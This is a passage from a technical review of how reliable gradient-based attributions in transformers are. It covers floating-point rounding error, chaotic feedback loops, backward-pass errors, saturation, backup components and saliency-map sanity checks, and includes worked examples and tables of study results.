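These Jacobian products also determine the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, so a network that amplifies small input changes can amplify rounding errors too. Suppose the activations stay the same size and each layer adds a relative error of $u$. Without amplification, the error after 50 layers is at most $50u$, or 20% in bf16, and usually much less because errors of opposite sign cancel. If each layer also enlarges existing errors by 10%, the bound rises to about $1{,}164u$. That is 0.007% in fp32 but more than 450% in bf16, where the first-order calculation no longer applies.

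### A risk score for transformers

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* works out how much rounding error each part of a transformer layer can add. If $X_L$ holds the final hidden states, its bound on their relative error is

$$u \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{M_l}{\|X_L\|} \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} (1 + \rho_k).$$

Here $uM_l$ limits the new error from layer $l$, and $\rho_k$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian of layer $k$'s residual branch.

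The attention part of $M_l$ grows with the size of the queries, keys and attention scores, because larger numbers have larger rounding errors. It also depends on how strongly the softmax responds to a change in the scores, and on the size of the values that the attention weights multiply. For layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, the contribution is proportional to

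$$\|x\|\,\frac{2\sigma^2 + s}{(\sigma^2 + s)^{3/2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries of $x$ and $s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When $s$ is negligible, this is $2\|x\|/\sigma$. It is large if the entries share a large mean and differ only slightly, as the logits of Pythia-70M do. A remainder term covers the layer's other operations.

Some constants in the bound depend on the hardware, so the paper replaces them with rough measurements and uses the result as a risk score. It tests the score on GPT-2 in bf16 and fp16, with fp32 as the reference. Over 18 runs, the average correlation between the score and the measured error was 0.37. Leaving out the factors for later layers lowered the average to 0.21, and including them improved the correlation in 17 of the 18 runs. The score therefore has some predictive value, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for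 only about 14% of the variation in the error.

The paper also replaced one low-precision layer at a time with its fp32 version and recorded how much the final error fell. The average rank correlation between the score and this reduction was 0.36. On average, about half of the three highest-scoring layers were among the three whose replacement reduced the error most, compared with a quarter expected by chance in a 12-layer model.

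In a separate training experiment, raising $s$ in layers chosen using the score reduced the largest error to 0.31%, compared with 0.85% for layers chosen at random. The average final error was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.124% and 0.128%, which is only about 2.5 times the machine precision of fp16.

### An avalanche or a small multiple of machine precision

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, describe much more dramatic behavior. They moved the input embedding of a language model by a distance $t$ and divided the resulting change in the final hidden state by $t$. They report three regimes:

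- **Stable:** below a distance of roughly $10^{-10}$ in fp32, rounding removed the change and the output stayed identical.
- **Chaotic:** slightly above that threshold, the ratio could reach millions and hardly depended on the direction of the move.
- **Signal-dominated:** at $t = 0.1$, the ratio was larger in directions with larger singular values, as the Jacobian predicts.

They call the chaotic behavior an avalanche, because a tiny change either disappears in the early layers or grows rapidly there.

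The huge ratios come largely from dividing by a tiny $t$. Suppose any change that survives rounding shifts the output by 0.0001, about the largest shift reported for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of prompts. The ratio is then a million at $t = 10^{-10}$ but only 0.001 at $t = 0.1$, far below 615, the largest singular value in the example. Averaging supports this explanation, since a single estimate in the most sensitive direction was above 900, while an average over 100 slightly shifted runs was close to 600.

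*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller errors. To distinguish ordinary rounding from programming mistakes in distributed training, the researchers changed the input of a 128-layer GPT model by about the machine precision of bf16 and measured the relative change in every layer. The change grew gradually but stayed within a small multiple of machine precision for both activations and gradients. Programming mistakes caused errors of around 100 times machine precision.

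| | Islam and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | trained, 8 and 20 billion parameters | 128 layers, newly initialized |
| Arithmetic | mainly fp32 | mainly bf16 |
| Input change | often far below one rounding step | about one rounding step |
| Measure | output change divided by input change | output change divided by output size |
| Result | ratios up to millions | small multiple of machine precision |

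These results are mostly compatible. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers of typical size 1 has length 64, so a shift of 0.0001 would be a relative error of about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, or 26 times the machine precision of fp32. But the largest shift that Islam and colleagues report is 0.015, which on the same assumption is nearly 4,000 times machine precision. Trained models may therefore amplify rounding much more on some inputs than the 128-layer test suggests.

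Jiang and colleagues' theory does not rule this out. They prove that transformer layers barely amplify small changes at initialization, but training can alter that. Their gradient bound also assumes that the backward pass is stable, which is what someone checking an attribution needs to find out.

Lee's comparison of bf16 and fp32 in Gemma-4 shows that a small forward error does not guarantee an accurate gradient. In the 48-layer model, the activations in the two formats differed by only about one to three times the machine precision of bf16, but the gradients in the lowest layers were almost unrelated.

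### When a model reads its own output

Rounding errors can grow over more steps when a model repeatedly reads its own output. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which a model receives the probability-weighted average of its next-token embeddings as its next input. The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the activations.

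Jones ran the same loops twice in fp64, changing only how they were batched, which changes the order of some additions. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the two runs moved more than 1% apart for 190 of 192 chaotic loops, while for 182 of 192 periodic loops they stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. Most of the differences in periodic loops stayed at the level of rounding error. With identical matrix shapes, all the repeated runs matched exactly, which confirms that rounding caused the separation.

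The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ also predicted the timing. If the two runs first differ by $d_1$, they should be 1% apart after about

$$\frac{\ln(0.01/d_1)}{\lambda}$$

steps. For $d_1 = 10^{-15}$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, that is about 100 steps. The measured times were close to the prediction, with a median ratio of 0.91. In bf16, however, even periodic loops separated within a step or two, so the exponent gave no useful warning at that precision.

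An attribution for a single prediction avoids this growth, but rounding can still change the generated text being explained. In greedy decoding, reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 2.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school math problems.

### Two sources of error in the gradient

The backward pass uses activations that already contain rounding errors, and it rounds its own results. Let $g_l$ be the exact backward signal at layer $l$ and $e_l$ its error. To first order,

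$$e_{l-1} \approx J_l^\top e_l + (\Delta J_l)^\top g_l + q_l ,$$

where $\Delta J_l$ is the change in the layer's Jacobian caused by inaccurate activations, and $q_l$ is new rounding in the backward pass. The forward error model contains no counterpart to $\Delta J_l$. In a linear network this term is zero, but in a strongly curved one it can dominate even when the activations are accurate to 1%.

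In Gemma-4, Lee traced most of the disagreement on image prompts to this term. The test carried a fixed backward signal from layer 21 to layer 11, using fp32 activations except in selected layers. The median cosine similarity to the fp32 result fell to 0.07 when only layers 19 to 21 used bf16 activations, but stayed at 0.93 or above when only layers 12 to 14 or only layers 15 to 18 did. The feed-forward sublayers at image tokens caused most of the sensitivity.

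The similarity between bf16 and fp32 gradients also depended on the prompt and the model. For Gemma-4's lowest layers, the median similarity was about 0.7 on text prompts of 200 to 350 tokens, 0.48 at about 730 tokens and $-0.13$ at about 2,260. Similarities were much higher for Qwen3.8-27B on the medical image prompts, ranging from 0.67 to 0.93.

Higher precision would make such a gradient reproducible but not necessarily faithful. On one prompt, a single image token accounted for 54% of the squared length of the fp32 gradient at layer 11. It represented a dark patch near the edge of a CT image, not the lesion the model was asked to locate. When Lee set the sensitive sublayers' outputs to zero at image tokens, the loss rose only from 0.653 to 0.697. Doing the same at text tokens raised it to 1.33. A heat map of gradient size would therefore highlight the dark patch because of a path that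 contributes little to the output.

Blocking the gradient through those sublayers made it much less sensitive to noise, but the new gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.35 with the original. As with relevance rules that freeze part of a network, the steadier result measures something different from the original gradient.

In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found an error that arises in the backward pass itself. After long training with FlashAttention-3, a fast implementation of attention, the gradients of a 450-million-parameter model became extremely large. Recomputing the attention backward pass in fp32 for just two layers reduced the gradient norm more than a hundredfold, while every forward activation stayed unchanged.

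Part of the error came from an inaccurate output that the forward pass had saved. The rest came from rounding the gradient of the attention scores. For one query, the exact gradients $g_j$ of its scores always add up to zero, and the query's gradient is

$$\alpha \sum_j g_j k_j ,$$

where $k_j$ are the keys and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Adding the same vector to every key therefore changes nothing. Rounding can break the zero sum, and the common part of the keys then leaks into the gradient.

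Their example has four keys whose first coordinate is 65,536, with $\alpha = 1/8$ and score gradients

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{1024},\; -1,\; -\tfrac{3}{1024},\; 0\right).$$

In bf16 the first entry rounds to 1, so the sum becomes $-3/1024$ instead of zero. The first coordinate of the query's gradient should also be zero, but the computed value is $-24$. In the trained model, the median error in the affected query gradients was 219% even after the forward pass was repaired. Restoring the zero sum reduced this error to 0.34% and made training steps take 4.7% longer. Attribution patching on queries uses the same gradient, so it could have the same error.

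### Attributions across precisions and hardware

A direct test would keep the weights and input fixed, change only the arithmetic or hardware, and compare the gradient attributions. No published study appears to have done this systematically.

The closest studies of attributions examine quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits and therefore also changes the function that the network computes. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared image classifiers before and after quantization using Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their average gradients. With 8-bit weights, the average correlation with the original maps was 0.98 for DenseNet161, 0.88 for ResNet18 and 0.67 for EfficientNet-B0. Some of the new maps may differ from the originals and still correctly explain the quantized models. The same applies to *Interpreting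 the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), which found that quantization changed how many neurons in language models had high attributions.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) compared saliency maps computed in fp16 and fp32 and found them nearly the same. Quality changed by no more than 5% in 98% of the results. But the paper's methods don't need gradients, so the test did not include a backward pass.

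Lee's measurements are the strongest reason to expect a problem in some language models, although they concern gradients of a training loss. Repeating a calculation on the same machine is a poor check, because Lee's repeated bf16 gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9989 with each other even on prompts where they were almost unrelated to the fp32 gradient.

A user can instead compute the attribution in both bf16 and fp32. If the two disagree, running the backward pass in fp32 on the bf16 activations shows whether the error comes from those activations or from rounding in the backward pass. The fp32 result also needs to be checked. Lee did this by adding relative noise of one part in a million to the activations, which left the fp32 gradients in Gemma-4 practically unchanged. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026) takes a more general approach and randomizes the rounding of individual operations.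 Repeating an attribution with this tool would show how much its scores vary because of rounding alone.

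## Wrong attributions that a stability check misses

An attribution can be wrong even when it agrees between bf16 and fp32 and between neighbouring inputs. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls insensitivity to small input changes a crucial property of any explanation method. This property doesn't guarantee correctness, since a method that returned the same picture for every input would also have it. Saturation, backup components and backward rules that discard information can all make an attribution wrong without making it noisy.

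### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off, as $1 - e^{-a}$ does for large $a$. Take the steeper version

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$$

at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. The output has risen by 0.993 from the baseline, but the gradient is $5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$, so gradient times input accounts for about 3% of the rise. The gradient is also fairly steady, since moving $x$ by 0.01 changes it by only 5%.

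A curvature check flags this case, because Zhang and Wang's reliability score for the move from 1 back to 0 is 2.5, far above their usual thresholds. But adding the second-order term only raises the estimated change from 0.034 to 0.12, and the Taylor series needs nine terms to come within 5% of the true value. Averaging the gradient at ten midpoints between 0 and 1 gives an estimate of 0.983.

Further along the plateau, the score gives a stronger warning, but the second-order term corrects less of the error. At $x = 3$ the score is 7.5, and the first- and second-order terms together predict a change of 0.00004 when the true change is almost 1.

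Attention weights saturate in the same way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a token with a small attention weight $\alpha$ gets a large one only after its attention score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, a rise of 6.9 brings the weight to about 0.5. The gradient predicts an increase in the weight of 0.007, or 0.031 with the second-order term.

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys for this reason. They remedy this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

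A curvature check gives no warning for the earlier function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

at $x = 2$. Its gradient and second derivative are both zero there, which makes the reliability score zero divided by zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. No cleverer local check could help, because within a distance of 1 from the input this function is the same as the constant function $f(x) = 1$, for which an attribution of zero is correct.

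Sundararajan and colleagues used this example to motivate a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Integrated gradients meets this requirement. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$.

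Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input helps only if some copies fall where the function slopes. With Gaussian noise, the expected gradient is the probability that the noisy $x$ is below 1, which is 0.04% for a standard deviation of 0.3 and 16% for a standard deviation of 1.

For an input feature, one extra backward pass at the baseline would also expose the problem, since gradient times distance is 2 there and 0 at the input. This does not help with a component inside the network, because computing the gradient at the patched activation requires running the patched model, and that run already gives the exact effect.

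### Backup components

Interpretability researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average. If another component takes over, the score hardly changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a minimal model of this:

$$F = q + (1 - q)\,b .$$

Here $q$ is the signal from the main component and $b$ is the signal from its backup, and both are 1 in the intact model. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$, and by symmetry the derivative with respect to $q$ is also 0. Removing only one component leaves $F$ at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

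This model is stable. If both signals fall by 1%, the output falls by 0.01%. The gradient also exactly matches the result of activation patching one component at a time, because both are zero. Gong and colleagues proved that any score based only on a component's own activation, derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact model can give a backup and an irrelevant component the same value.

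A second derivative that involves both components does reveal the backup, since $\partial^2 F/\partial q\,\partial b = -1$. But with three interchangeable components,

$$F = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)(1-c),$$

every second derivative is zero when all three signals are 1, and only the third derivative shows the redundancy. Someone who does not know how many backups exist cannot know which order of derivative to compute.

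In a well-documented case from GPT-2, three attention heads contribute much of the output's signal for the right name on the names task. Removing all three lowers the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

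They then tested how well different methods find the eight backups among the other 133 heads. The table gives each method's AUC. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.581 |
| Gradient after removing the three main heads | 0.767 |
| Change in ablation effect when the main heads are removed | 0.941 |

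Following a path did not help here. A gradient-based version of the last method, which also compares estimates before and after the removal, scored 0.938. Gradients can therefore find the backups almost as well as ablation, but only if the user knows which heads are the main ones and removes them first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

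Attention can also compensate within a single head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, consider three tokens with attention weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and values $(1, 1, 0)$. If the first token's attention score drops, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which carries the same value, and the output stays at 1. For weights $s$ and derivatives $g$ of the output with respect to those weights, the gradient for score $j$ is

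$$s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

which is zero for both useful tokens. Edin and colleagues recompute the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads some weight to tokens with different values, so the differences no longer vanish. With weights of $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, for example, the expression gives 0.08 for the first token.

A related error arises when later layers partly cancel a component's direct effect. Suppose a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time and averaging the absolute estimates, so the two parts no longer cancel in every pass.

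Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on when another component fails. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and gradually moved the signal of the most important neurons from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a downstream component followed a straight line,

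$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope contributes more to the correct answer's score as the main signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered that score by 2.1 in the intact model but raised it by as much as 3.9 once the main signal was reduced far enough.

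The two accounts are more similar than they look, because the backup's contribution in Gong and colleagues' model, $1 - q$, is also a straight line, which happens to be zero in the intact model. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most backups, an ordinary attribution can detect them, but they will show up as evidence against the answer. This is correct for the intact model but misleading about what happens after an ablation.

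### Redundancy in small transformers

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with ablation in four-layer transformers that had learned to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model's 20 components were 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward sublayers. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11, using nine random seeds for reversal and ten for sorting. A component counted as "underrated" if it ranked at least six places lower by gradient than by ablation effect, and "overrated" if it ranked at least six places higher.

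| | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between gradient and ablation effect | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy lost without the top two underrated components | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy lost without the top two overrated components | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |

For sorting, the correlation ranged from $-0.18$ to 0.64 depending on the seed. The overrated heads clustered in the second layer and the underrated ones in the last. Gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a head's layer may explain part of its rank.

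On reversal, the gradient clearly undervalued components that mattered. The sorting results are harder to interpret, because removing the "overrated" components lowered accuracy more than removing the "underrated" ones. Redundancy explains this. Removing the overrated components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points each, but removing them all at once lowered it by 43.8. In two of the ten models, removing them all reduced accuracy to zero.

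Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss for one component, not with the sum of the losses. With about 3.5 overrated heads per model, the individual losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that. This is still strong evidence of redundancy. It also suggests that the gradient was partly right about these components and that single ablations understated their importance.

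Ye's gradient score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights. Engineers often use this score to decide what to prune. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations instead, so the study is only indirect evidence about it.

### Clean maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heat maps changed. The maps from plain gradients changed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps throughout, and these resembled the output of an edge detector. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs changed almost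 immediately, but the outline of the object remained visible, largely because both methods multiply by the input.

A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained why some relevance rules behave similarly. Under the $z^+$-rule, every matrix in the backward product has only non-negative entries. Suppose each layer shares out relevance by

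$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting with all the relevance on the first output gives $(0.572, 0.428)$ after five layers, and starting with all of it on the second gives $(0.570, 0.430)$, so the two classes get practically the same explanation. In VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

This backward pass would count as stable in a stability analysis, because it shrinks any difference in its starting signal. But choosing a different class also changes that signal, so the effect of the choice fades too. Of the modified backward rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT and LRP rules with enough negative relevance avoided this problem. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, avoided it because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.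 The maps from those LRP rules were noisy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the result of the randomization test. A standard digit image contains only the digit, so a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and both maps can be reasonable. Yona and Greenfeld created tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's, such as detecting whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. This shows that its maps can depend on training, but it does not answer the objection about later layers, because training also changes the early layers.

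Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more serious problem, which is that the test favors maps that change, so pure noise scores well. They proved that uncorrelated maps achieve nearly the best possible score on a standard measure of image similarity, which favors methods affected by shattered gradients. Randomizing only the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so a pixel that doesn't affect their output should remain irrelevant. In a residual network, skip connections can also preserve much of the network's output.

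Binder and colleagues also covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly outperformed gradients on this test, but they could still be insensitive to the class. If a photograph shows one object, a map that marks the object will do well whether or not it explains why the network chose that class.

Whether a method passes a randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP maps made before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but a structural similarity of only about 0.5. Passing is a minimum requirement, as *GeoXplain* (2026) notes about its own checks on a weather model. Failing calls for a closer look at why the map stayed the same. Comparing the maps for two classes is a simpler test of whether the last layer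 affects them, and it leaves the network intact.

### Which check finds which failure

The failures differ in how far from the original computation one has to go to see them.

| What it takes | Failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Local calculation | Gradient differs between nearby inputs | Compare the two gradients |
| | Rounding error | Repeat in higher precision |
| | Smooth curvature, including exponential saturation | Compare the second-order term with the first |
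| | Direct and indirect effects nearly cancel | Block one layer's gradient at a time |
| Path or larger step | Flat plateau | Compute gradients along the way to the baseline |
| | Saturated attention | Recompute the softmax exactly |
| Intervention | Backup components | Remove the main component, then test the others |
| | Map ignores later layers | Change the class or randomize those layers |
| | Relevance disagrees with the effect of removal | Remove the feature |

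Interventions do not have to cover every component. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with the largest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest to set a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. But if a main component is set aside, it stays active during the test and its backups remain hidden. Repeating the test with the main components removed would expose the backups.
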